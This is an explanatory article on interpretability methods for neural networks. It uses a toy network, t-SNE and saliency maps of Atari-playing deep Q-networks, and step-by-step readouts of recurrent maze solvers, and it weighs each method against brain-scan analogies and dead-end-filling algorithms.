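# Visualising how neural networks work through a problem, step by step

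## What is recorded, and why it is compared with a brain scan

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a chess position or a question, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers inside the network by trial and correction, so nobody writes the rule that connects input to output, and the finished program gives answers without explaining them. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network gets from one to the other. Some of them record its internal activity at successive moments while it runs on a problem, then turn the recordings into pictures, such as a path that grows through a maze, a chess move that rises and falls in the ranking, or a trail of dots across a map.

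Some of these pictures look like a record of thinking, including false starts, and they are usually compared with brain scans. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded networks that had learned to play three Atari games. They likened their method to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the technique behind most pictures of the human brain at work, because both reveal structure in recorded activity. Their pictures also showed a kind of dead end in Breakout, a game where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Once few bricks remained, the program kept returning to the same situations as the ball went round in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks. The team took this as a sign that the player was stuck. The comparison with brain scans is still used, and Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* describes researchers who want to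 scan the "brains" of language models.

How far the comparison holds depends on what the recording contains, and a very small network is enough to show that.

### A network of four units

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks, a unit passes on zero if its sum is negative.

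Suppose the task is to report which of two patches of light is brighter. The input is a pair of brightness values, left and right. Layer 1 has units A and B, and layer 2 has units C and D:

- A = 2 × left + 0.5 × right
- B = right − left
- C = A − 2 × B
- D = 0.5 × A + B

If C is larger than D, the output is "left"; otherwise it is "right". This example uses hand-picked weights to keep the sums easy. In a real network, training sets the weights. NeuWriteSD's *Deep neural networks help us read your mind* (2015) explains for general readers that nobody tells a unit what to compute.

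If the input is (1, 2), the right patch is brighter. A is then 3 and B is 1, so C is 3 − 2 = 1, D is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the output is "right". A run from input to output is called a forward pass. The full set of activations at one point in the run is a hidden state, written as a vector. Here, the hidden state is (3, 1) after layer 1 and (1, 2.5) after layer 2. A snapshot is a stored copy of a hidden state with a note of when it occurred.

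A snapshot holds only these numbers. The pair (3, 1) doesn't include a patch of light or the word "left" or "right". Snapshots of working networks differ from this one mainly in being larger. Zahavy and colleagues stored 512 activations for each of 120,000 game states, about 61 million numbers in all, from the last hidden layer alone.

### Four kinds of step

A sequence of snapshots needs a unit of progress, and researchers use four. The same-looking trail of dots means something different in each case.

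When each step is a layer, the sequence of snapshots follows one input through the network to its output. In the toy network, the snapshots are (3, 1) and then (1, 2.5). The number of steps is fixed in advance. Each layer has its own weights, so the first number in one snapshot may not represent the same thing as the first number in the next.

Other networks apply the same layer repeatedly, so each step is an iteration. If the toy network reused layer 2, its snapshots would be (3, 1), (1, 2.5), (0, 3), (0, 3). Further iterations would change nothing, so (0, 3) is a fixed point. Of the four kinds of sequence, this one comes closest to showing how an attempt develops, because the same weights act on the same kind of state each time.

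In the Atari recordings the step is a move in a game. The player there was a deep Q-network, a design from the company DeepMind that takes in the last few frames of the screen and outputs, for each joystick action, an estimate of the reward to come. Every move triggers a fresh forward pass on a new set of frames, and no hidden state carries over from the previous one. A trail through these snapshots therefore records where the game went. It does not record deliberation over a single move. (Some other game-playing networks do carry a hidden state forward, and some run several iterations before each move, so it pays to check which design produced a given picture.)

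Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces each token in one forward pass through all its layers, then adds it to the input for the next pass. The recording is a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. A reader can follow the calculation for a single token across the layers, or follow the text along the tokens as the model builds on what it has already written.

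### Reading a snapshot, and changing it

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into something a person can read. One option is to apply the network's own last stage to the hidden state. In the toy network, that stage compares two numbers, so it also works on layer 1. The state there is (3, 1), and the first number is larger, so the readout is "left". The final output was "right", but this difference does not necessarily mean that the network first chose left and then corrected itself.

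The weights rule out that explanation. Applied to layer 1, the comparison gives "left" whenever the left patch is more than a sixth as bright as the right one, which is true of nearly every input anyone would try. The apparent first guess comes from applying the final comparison to a layer whose numbers represent something else.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains separately to predict a chosen fact from a network's hidden states. A probe for "the right patch is brighter" would soon learn that B is above zero in exactly those cases, and it would always be right. But given (4, 5), the network computes 8.5 for C and 6.25 for D and outputs "left", although the right patch is brighter. The probe's perfect score shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not how the later layers use it.

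To find out what the later layers use, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state and watching the output. Ablation removes part of the state, usually by setting it to zero. Patching replaces a part with one from another run. Steering adds a chosen fixed vector, or direction, to the whole state. All the changes below are to layer 1, during the run on (1, 2).

| Change to layer 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
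|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 2.5) | right |
| Ablate A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | right |
| Ablate B | (3, 0) | (3, 1.5) | left |
| Patch in A from a run on (4, 0) | (8, 1) | (6, 5) | left |
| Steer by (1, −1) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | left |

Unit A has a larger activation than unit B, so a picture that showed activation as brightness would make A more prominent. Yet ablating A does not change the answer, while ablating B reverses it. Ablation also works on networks large enough to be useful. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) describes how Hilton and colleagues ablated features to blind a game-playing agent to one type of enemy, leaving its other abilities intact.

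### What a brain scanner measures

fMRI does not detect neurons firing. It detects a magnetic change in blood. Active neurons use up oxygen, the body sends in more blood, and the delivery normally overshoots, so the blood in a busy region ends up richer in oxygen than before. The scanner registers that surplus as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD.

The signal peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, by which time a person may have finished the thought. Each measurement also covers many cells. A scanner builds its image from small boxes called voxels, and *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* put the best machines of 2004 at about 150,000 voxels per brain, each the size of a grain of rice. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so the average voxel covered more than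 half a million of them. Scanners have become sharper since then, but blood flow limits the detail they can capture, because the smallest patch of tissue whose blood supply responds on its own is hundreds of microns across, far larger than a neuron. The signal also mostly reflects input arriving at groups of neurons, according to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, whereas a network's activation is the output of one unit.

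Even the direction of a BOLD change can be misleading. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental tasks such as calculation and measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant response, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to BOLD. The mismatch arises because the blood supply does not increase by more than the tissue needs. If oxygen use in a voxel rises by 23% and blood flow by only about 5%, the standard model predicts that BOLD will fall by 1.3%, and a conventional reading would mark that voxel as less active. The two measures agreed better when averaged over larger areas. Where BOLD rose during calculation, average oxygen use also rose, but where BOLD fell, average oxygen use showed no matching drop.

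A network on a computer has none of these problems. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah notes that a researcher can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to the same units. They can also inspect the connections and their weights. Neuroscientists can silence or trigger living neurons with light, but anyone with a copy of a network can set any activation to any value, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment on an identical copy.

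Recording a network still has practical limits. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so repeating a run exactly requires the same random choices. Outsiders cannot record a commercial model whose owner keeps the weights private. A recording can also be exact but incomplete, as the Atari one was, because someone has to decide which layers to keep.

These are limits of access and storage, but interpreting the recordings is harder. The toy network's recording was flawless, yet it still led to the false "left", which could be detected only by checking the weights. That can be done by hand for four units, but not for billions of weights. Neuroscience has no proven method to offer either. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argued that there is little empirical evidence that the field's standard analysis tools quickly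 find what they are meant to find, and proposed testing them on artificial networks.

### Five things called a dead end

The phrase "dead end" fits at least five different events, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The Breakout player's problem was that it kept ending up in the same situations. The map of hidden states made this behaviour easy to spot, but a video of the game would also have shown it. The repetition does not imply that the network tried a plan internally and rejected it.

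A maze-solving network's readout might draw a path down one corridor at an early iteration and down a different corridor later. The early path could be a real candidate route that was dropped during the computation, which would be an internal event, or it could be an artefact like the toy network's "left". Altering the part of the hidden state that carries the early path can help to distinguish the two. If that path influenced the result, the alteration should change the output.

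A network that iterates can also settle into a wrong state. When the looped version of the toy network gets the input (4, 0), where the left patch is plainly brighter, its snapshots run (8, 0), (8, 4), (0, 8) and then stop changing. The network wrongly outputs "right", and more iterations won't correct it.

The same run contains a lost solution, meaning a correct answer that is readable at an intermediate step but absent from the final output. At (8, 4) the comparison gives "left", which is correct, and without the loop the network would have stopped there. Settling on a wrong answer and losing a solution often occur separately. A network can settle on a wrong answer without ever passing through the right one, and an ordinary layered network, which has no loop to settle in, can still lose a solution between its middle and its end. Whether a solution counts as lost also depends on the readout.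 On the input (4, 5) the toy network is wrong, and the final comparison gives "left" at both layers, so that readout never finds a correct answer, but the probe on unit B finds one in layer 1.

Abandoned lines of reasoning are easiest to see when a language model writes out its working. The model may start on a method, write that the method fails and begin again, and any reader can mark where this happens. Finding out whether the hidden states changed course at the same place requires snapshots from the tokens on either side.

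## Maps of a game-playing network's activity

Zahavy and colleagues at the Technion in Haifa mapped the hidden states of deep Q-networks playing the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, with each dot standing for one moment in a game. They used the maps to describe each network's strategy and its faults, and claimed that the groupings of dots explain why deep Q-networks play well. That claim needs more support than a map can give, partly because of how the dots get their positions.

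### From the game to the recording

A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward for each action, with later rewards counting for less. During training, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimate for the chosen action closer to a target, which is the reward received plus a slightly reduced version of the highest estimate for the next screen. The algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings suit games with very different scores.

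After training, the team let the network play and recorded the 120,000 snapshots described earlier from its last hidden layer. The network's estimate for each action is a weighted sum of this layer's activations. The team saved the screen image and the network's estimates with each snapshot. They also wrote code to extract facts from the raw frames, such as the player's position, the number of lives left and, in Seaquest, the oxygen level.

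Principal component analysis (PCA) then cut each snapshot from 512 numbers to 50. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and records where each state lies along them. A second method of reducing dimensions, t-SNE, then draws the map. A reviewer for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the study appeared, asked why both methods were needed. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes PCA as a typical first stage before t-SNE, and the usual reason is that it saves computing time. However, PCA can discard a direction that varies little but still determines the output.

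### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It first converts distances between hidden states into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between states $i$ and $j$ in the 50 dimensions, then state $i$ gives state $j$ the share

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Near neighbours get large shares and distant states get almost nothing. Each state $i$ has its own width $\sigma_i$, which sets how far its neighbourhood reaches. The user chooses only the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have. The algorithm then adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until $2^{H_i}$ equals the perplexity, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$. The Technion team set the perplexity to 30. To get one value per pair, t-SNE combines the two directions as $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}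 + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of states.

On the flat map, a different formula turns the distance $m_{ij}$ between two dots into a probability:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + m_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + m_{kl}^2)^{-1}}$$

The dots usually start in random positions. The algorithm then moves them in small steps, 3,000 of them in this study, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

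$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because $p_{ij}$ multiplies each term, the cost rises steeply when true neighbours end up far apart, and much less when unrelated states end up close together. $q_{ij}$ also falls off more slowly with distance than $p_{j|i}$, which leaves room to spread out moderately distant states that would otherwise crowd into the centre. The 120,000 states form about 7.2 billion pairs, so the team used a faster approximation called Barnes-Hut.

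For example, suppose states A and B are 1 apart and state C is 2 from each of them. With σ = 1, the weights relative to A are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 for B and exp(−2) = 0.135 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.82 and 0.18, with a perplexity of about 1.6. Relative to B, the shares are likewise 0.82 for A and 0.18 for C. C is equally far from A and B, so their shares relative to C are 0.5 each, whatever its σ. When the shares are combined and each pair is counted once, AB has 0.545 of the total, and AC and BC have 0.227 each.

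A map with A and B 1 apart and C 1.95 from each reproduces those shares, and so does a map with A and B 0.1 apart and C 1.19 from each. The mismatch that the method minimises is therefore zero for both, which leaves no basis for choosing between them, even though C is about twice as far from A as B is on the first map and about twelve times as far on the second.

If C moves outwards until it is 10 from A and B, the algorithm widens σ for A and B from 1 to 5.7 to keep the perplexity at 1.6. Every probability then comes out as before, so the same maps still fit perfectly, and C's dot can stay where it was even though C is now five times as far away.

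### Gaps, sizes and clusters that may not exist

A t-SNE setting that gives a faithful map of one data set can fail on a larger sample of the same kind. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested three equal clusters in a row, with the second gap five times as wide as the first. According to the documentation for smallvis, a t-SNE software package, perplexities of 50 and 100 roughly reproduced those gaps when each cluster had 50 points, though they distorted the clusters themselves. With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity tested recovered the layout.

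Cluster size is no more reliable. Since each state gets its own σ, t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. A large patch on an Atari map therefore does not show that the network's activity varied more in those situations. It also does not show that the player spent more time in them, which a reader could only check by counting the dots.

A visible cluster also doesn't guarantee a real one. Earlier theory had shown that t-SNE keeps well-separated, round clusters apart, so clusters of that kind do appear on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the strength of the clustering in the data cannot always be recovered from the map. In one of its examples, t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from data whose points are all nearly the same distance from one another. In another, adding a single badly placed point turns two obvious clusters into a shapeless blob.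 The paper also proves that no t-SNE map can show one point as extremely far from all the rest, whatever the data, which is the problem C had above.

Consecutive screens in Breakout differ by a few pixels, so many of a state's 30 or so effective neighbours may come from the same second or two of play. A long strand of dots can therefore reflect only the order in which the screens were recorded.

t-SNE is designed to keep closely neighbouring states together, and a researcher can check this by looking at the game screens for neighbouring dots. The Technion team built a viewer for this purpose, in which clicking on a dot brought up its game screen.

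### What the maps showed in three games

The viewer also coloured the dots by estimated value, time or any of the extracted facts, and drew arrows from each state to the next. The team looked for clusters with a clear entrance and exit, and treated these as options. In reinforcement learning, an option is a routine that, once started, runs until it reaches a set end.

In Breakout, the team found such a routine for carving a tunnel through the left side of the wall. A ball that gets through the tunnel bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks and scores quickly. Colouring the dots by time revealed the loop described earlier. Dots from well-separated times sat together, and their screens showed the same few positions recurring. The team interpreted this as the player being stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves although better ones exist. Testing that interpretation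 would require making small changes to the player and checking whether its score rises.

In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and picks up divers while its oxygen runs down. Surfacing refills the oxygen if a diver is aboard but otherwise costs a life. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the network had a diver. With a diver aboard, the network began a refuelling routine at one of two places on the map, depending on its oxygen level, and both led to the same final cluster. A separate region contained states in which it went up to refill before it needed to. Without a diver, the network rose almost to the surface as its oxygen fell and kept shooting, but had learned not to surface completely. It never collected more than two divers and never entered the bottom third of the screen. Its value estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise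 when a diver was available or already aboard.

The Pacman player collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. When few bricks remained, it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. States with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster. The box is worth 100 points, against 1 for an ordinary brick, yet the network gave these states a low value. The team first concluded that the network had not yet learned the right value.

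One of the ICML reviewers pointed out that clipping would affect this interpretation. If the algorithm clips every reward at 1, the network never receives more for the box than for a brick, so the rewards don't train it to value the box more highly. An expanded version of the study attributes the low value to clipping. Clipping explains why the box isn't valued above a brick, but not why these states scored lower than others. The map correctly showed a group of states with an odd value, but the first explanation of that value was wrong because the cause lay in the training procedure, which recordings of the finished network don't contain.

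### Saliency maps and the diver

Two of the study's more striking claims also rely on saliency maps, which are images of the game screen that highlight the pixels that most affect the network's output. The team computed the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the estimate would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel.

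In the toy network from the previous section, the margin in favour of "right" on the input (1, 2) is D − C = 2.75 × right − 4 × left, so the gradient is 2.75 for the right patch and −4 for the left. A saliency map that ignored the sign would highlight the left patch more strongly, although the right patch is brighter and the output is "right". Saliency measures sensitivity, so a pixel can be influential even if the network has not identified an object there.

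In Seaquest, a saliency map highlighted a diver while the player was shooting at it. Zahavy and colleagues inferred from the map and the shooting that the network sometimes mistook divers for enemies. The map shows that the network was sensitive to the diver, but a player that fires at anything in its path would look the same.

The other claim was that the network relied on the score display. In Breakout, clearing the wall brings up a new one that differs from the first only in the score on the screen, and the best players of the time scored around 450 of the 896 points available. Saliency maps highlighted the digits. In Seaquest, one move that took the score from three digits to four also produced a long jump on the map. The length of that jump is weak evidence because t-SNE does not preserve long distances, and measuring it in the original 512 activations would have been better. The ICML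 reviewers also noticed that a pink object had vanished from the screen during the same move, which could also explain the jump. Running the network on one screen with the extra digit erased and another with the object restored would separate the two causes. The team suggested training a player without the score pixels, but did not do it.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that gradient maps are hard to read because the tiny changes they describe can push a screen towards images that no game would produce. They blurred a small patch of the screen instead and measured the change in the network's scores for each action:

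$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the list of action scores, $I$ the original screen and $I'$ the screen with one patch blurred. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives a map. Blurring a ball leaves it on the screen but gives the network less information about where it is.

Unlike the Technion team, the researchers also tested their method on a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels to the screen that gave away an expert player's next move, and trained some networks with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the networks trained with real hints. In a survey of 31 students, 48% picked the hint-reading player as the more robust of the two after watching ordinary video, and 26% did so after seeing the saliency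 maps. The experiment is good evidence that the maps can find a strong, simple dependence. It is much weaker support for the same paper's claim that its Breakout player enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, since nobody knew in advance whether such a mode existed.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps in 90 papers. They found 46 claims about players, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the players' behaviour, and only three had support from a further experiment. They gave the Technion claim about the diver as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" a diver.

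In their own method, they first rewrote each claim as a prediction. If the Breakout player has learned to aim at tunnels, then moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of any object, and a player trained with a different algorithm from the Technion's. Because they changed the game itself, every test screen was one the game could draw. When they shifted the wall sideways or mirrored it, the saliency did not reliably follow the tunnel, nor did it when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The result rules out a general skill of aiming at tunnels wherever they are. The player may still have learned to use a tunnel in the place where it normally makes one.

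The second test was on Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting it every few moves, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The changes altered how much reward the player collected, usually because it died earlier. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in normal play. For the maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. It took editing the display to establish that a network that plays Atari games can depend on the score, as the Technion team suspected of theirs, and the saliency maps were a poor guide to how much each edit would harm play.

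The researchers found little support for a third belief, that enemies in Amidar light up as they come closer. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was already weak and differed in sign from one enemy to the next. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, it was close to zero for all five. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

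### Do the clusters explain good play?

Zahavy and colleagues argued that a deep Q-network succeeds because it groups game states into regions and learns a separate policy for each. Much of their best evidence is about where the player went, including the order of the bonus bricks, the limit of two divers, the unvisited bottom of the screen and the Breakout loop. The map made these facts quicker to find than watching many replays would, as one ICML reviewer noted, but a log of the games also contains them.

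The hidden states do support the narrower claim that the network responds similarly to related situations, but some of that similarity is unavoidable. The value estimates are weighted sums of the mapped activations, so nearly identical hidden states must receive nearly identical estimates. This partly explains why the map divides neatly when coloured by value. Similar screens also tend to produce similar activations in any network, including an untrained one. The study has no control map made from a network with random weights, which would show how much of the grouping appears without training.

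It also reports no intervention on the hidden states. Researchers could find the direction in the 512 activations that best separates two clusters, remove it from every state and let the network keep playing. If the grouping matters, the score should fall further than it does when they remove random directions of the same size. Comparing players would also help. If clustering causes success, strong players should show more of it than weak ones, measured in the full hidden states rather than on the map. Without such results, we know only that a successful network has these clusters, and a failing one might have them too.

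Greydanus and colleagues made the related complaint that the Technion analysis works outside the network and gives no insight into what the player perceives. This is too harsh a criticism of the map, because every dot comes from the network's own activations. It is a fairer criticism of the models the Technion team later built from the map.

### From maps to models, and to other players

Reading the maps by hand was slow and required experience, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated it for Breakout and Pacman in *Visualizing Dynamics*. They fitted a semi-Markov decision process, a model in which the player moves between a small number of situations and may take many moves to get from one to the next. The method sorts the states into 20 clusters, counts how often play passes from each cluster to every other, and draws these transitions as arrows over the t-SNE map. A state joins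 a cluster only if the two moves before it and the two after it also lie close to the cluster's centre. Out of 160 iterations, the team kept the model with the lowest entropy, the one in which the next cluster was most predictable.

The diagrams look orderly, with few arrows leaving each cluster, but the method favours that order by keeping neighbouring moves together and selecting for predictability. One Breakout cluster again matched the carving of the left tunnel. The method also groups states by their two map coordinates and their estimated value, so any false gap that t-SNE creates can pass into the model. As checks, the paper reports that the model's values for the clusters correlated highly with the network's estimates, and that in most clusters, following the model's preferred transitions was associated with higher reward. It acknowledges that it still lacked quantitative results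 for the likelihood criteria it proposed for ranking rival models.

The expanded version of the original study added a practical test. The team built a model from 100 recorded games and applied it to 60 others. They marked a test game for ejection once its moves looked more like those of low-scoring games than those of high-scoring ones. The remaining games scored above the average for the whole test set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. These results show that the model can detect signs of a game going badly in games it was not built from, which is stronger evidence for the model than a diagram alone. The percentages do not measure an improvement in play, because nobody took over from the network in the ejected games.

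Such and colleagues extended the approach to many more players. They released networks trained with seven learning algorithms across 55 Atari games, along with software that draws maps of their activations. Each training run produces its own internal code, so activations from different networks cannot be placed on the same map. To compare players, the team instead mapped the 1,024 bits of the game's own memory, which mean the same thing whichever network is playing. In Seaquest, players trained by two very different algorithms appeared in the same part of this map because both had settled on the same mediocre strategy, while a third algorithm's player appeared elsewhere. The team could see the same split in videos of the games, and making the map did not require recording any network's activity.

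## Mazes: drawing the provisional answer after each iteration

The Atari maps cannot show how a network arrived at any one move. But when a network iterates on a single problem, researchers can run its output stage after every iteration, not just the last, and draw the answer it would have given if it had stopped there.

Maze solvers of this kind take an image of a maze and return an image of the route. The hidden state changes by the rule

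$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)$$

where $x$ is the maze and $F$ is the repeated block of layers, with the same weights each time. An output stage $g$ turns the last hidden state into the answer. The provisional readout applies $g$ earlier as well:

$$y(t) = g(h(t))$$

For each pixel, $y(t)$ gives a probability that the pixel lies on the route. Reading out $y(t)$ does not affect the run, because $y(t)$ never feeds back into $h(t)$.

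The provisional answer can still mislead for the same reason as the toy network's false "left", especially if $g$ is trained only on hidden states from the end of a run. Shared weights make this less likely than when researchers apply an ordinary chess network's output stage to its earlier layers.

### One pixel over five iterations

The output stage gives each pixel two scores, one for "on the route" and one for "off the route". The probability that the pixel is on the route is $1/(1+e^{-(\text{on}-\text{off})})$, and a black-and-white picture shows the pixel as route if this exceeds 0.5. The numbers below are made-up values for a pixel in a dead-end side corridor.

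| Iteration | On | Off | Probability | Drawn as route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 | yes |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.08 | no |

The pixel's probability fell by only 0.15 at iteration 4 and by 0.37 at iteration 5. In black and white, however, the pixel vanishes at iteration 4 and the picture does not change at iteration 5, so the network appears to rule out the corridor at iteration 4. Shades of grey avoid this problem, and the best-known maze pictures use them.

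### Two routes, then one

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 small mazes, 9 × 9, and tested them on larger ones, 13 × 13. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target path exactly. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when the team let them run for five more. (This early design took in the maze only at the start, so its $F$ had no $x$.)

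The team then drew the provisional answer after each iteration for a network trained with six iterations. At iteration 4, the output showed two routes leaving the red start square. Confidence then rose along one route and fell along the other until the output matched the target at iteration 7. The output was still correct at iteration 8, but a few pixels flipped at iteration 9.

Iteration 9 is a small example of the network losing a solution it had already found, and it came after the six iterations used in training. To allow for such losses, the team scored the answer from whichever iteration had the highest average confidence. The pictures come from one maze, which the paper calls representative, so they do not show how often two routes appear.

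The same readout was easier to interpret on the study's parity task and harder on its chess puzzles. In the parity task, the network received a string of ones and zeros and had to report at each position whether the number of ones so far was odd. Its outputs settled from the first position to the last, as they would if a person worked along the string. On chess puzzles, confidence was the same for every square after one iteration, and by iteration 15 several squares stood out. The team described the network as considering several rook moves and a queen check, but the output scores each square separately and does not pair a starting square with a destination, so viewers partly infer the moves themselves.

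The pictures are not enough to show that the maze network considered two routes and rejected one, because a procedure that never considers a route at all can produce the same sequence. The same applies to the maze pictures from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network better known for Sudoku.

### Filling in dead ends

Dead-end filling is a classical way to solve a maze. It looks for every open cell, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour, and walls it up. It then repeats until no such cell remains. Here S is the start and G the goal:

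```
S --- a --- b --- c --- G
            |
            d --- f
            |
            e
```

In round 1, e and f each have one neighbour, so both are removed. That leaves d with only b as a neighbour, so d is removed in round 2. In round 3, every remaining cell has two neighbours, and the route is S, a, b, c, G.

A drawing made after round 1 would show the true route with a branch at b. The branch is a corridor that the procedure hasn't finished filling, though it looks like a second option under consideration. The two routes at iteration 4 could appear for the same reason.

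The procedure fails if the maze contains a loop. Suppose a passage joins f to c. Round 1 still removes e, but b, d, f and c now form a ring in which every cell has at least two neighbours. Later rounds therefore remove no cells, and the "solution" includes both routes around the ring.

### Maps of what has stopped changing

Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, found signs of dead-end filling with a different kind of picture. In one of their tasks, the network sees a whole maze but outputs only the next move (up, down, left or right), so no route is available to draw. They instead compared the hidden state at each maze position with its value at the last iteration $T$:

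$$d(t) = |h(t) - h(T)|$$

Positions that still differed from their final value were blue, and those that had reached it were white. The dead ends turned white first. By iteration 90 in one 35 × 35 maze, the remaining blue traced the best path from player to goal. The team wrote that the network "appears to learn a parallel algorithm that starts with the dead ends". The network's choice of move settled only once the state around the player had settled, and in a 61 × 61 maze the choice settled without the whole path becoming visible.

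The order in which cells turn white is evidence against some alternative explanations. For example, if the network had spread distances outwards from the goal, the cells near the goal should have settled first. But a white cell is only one whose state has reached its final value, which doesn't show that the network has marked it as off the route. The map can also only be drawn after the run ends, because it needs the final state $h(T)$.

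In a simplified game of Pong, where the network moves a paddle under a ball, similar maps showed a signal spreading out from the ball. The network output "right" by default. When the ball was on the left, the output changed to "left" once the signal reached the paddle. When the ball was on the right, the signal never reached it, and the default happened to be correct. The team found the maps harder to interpret on a task that involved fetching a key and opening a door.

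Another option is to plot the change from each state to the next, $h(t+1) - h(t)$. The choice matters if a network never settles. If the state ends up alternating between two values, a map of successive changes stays coloured, while a map of differences from the final state alternates between blank and coloured, even though the network is repeating the same cycle throughout.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran a solver called DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400. Its hidden state was jumping back and forth between two points on 79 of 100 mazes of size 9 × 9, and on at least 88 of 100 at each larger size they tabulated. The answer was still correct. Many hidden states can give the same output, and once the maze is solved, the training doesn't favour one of them over another.

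### Testing the resemblance to an algorithm

DT-Net comes from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), which changed the earlier design so that the maze enters again at every iteration, as in the equation for $F$ above. In one test, the researchers let such a network solve a maze, then set its entire hidden state to zero after 50 iterations, and it solved the maze again. The network can therefore rebuild its answer from the maze alone, but many procedures would pass that test.

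Knutson and colleagues implemented dead-end filling and compared it with DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes. Agreement on mazes with loops is much stronger evidence of similarity, because any two perfect solvers would agree on mazes without them. On the mazes with loops, DT-Net made the algorithm's characteristic mistake of leaving the loops in its answer.

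The second test used mazes whose start had several openings. Every maze in DT-Net's training had its start at a dead end, with a single way out. Dead-end filling does not need this, because it never walls up the start. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72% when the start had several openings, and it got worse as the number of openings rose. The researchers found no clear pattern in the errors. Some answers were wrong by a pixel or two, and others were missing large parts of the path. The researchers concluded that DT-Net had learned dead-end filling only approximately.

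They also trained new networks on mazes that included a few loops. Accuracy on loops rose sharply, but the networks were worse at scaling to larger mazes, and the team could no longer match them to any algorithm it knew. These experiments show that a solver can closely resemble dead-end filling on one family of mazes and depart from it after a change that should make no difference. They don't test NeuralSolver, which has a different architecture and training scheme.

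### Solvers that generate the answer as an image

Image generators also work in repeated steps, and here the solution can seem to arrive all at once. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network on a million pairs of images, each an unsolved maze and the same maze with its route in red. The training images were blends of the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

with $x_0$ the unsolved maze and $x_1$ the solved one. From any blend, the network predicts the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To solve a new maze it starts at $t = 0$ and moves a little way in the predicted direction at each step.

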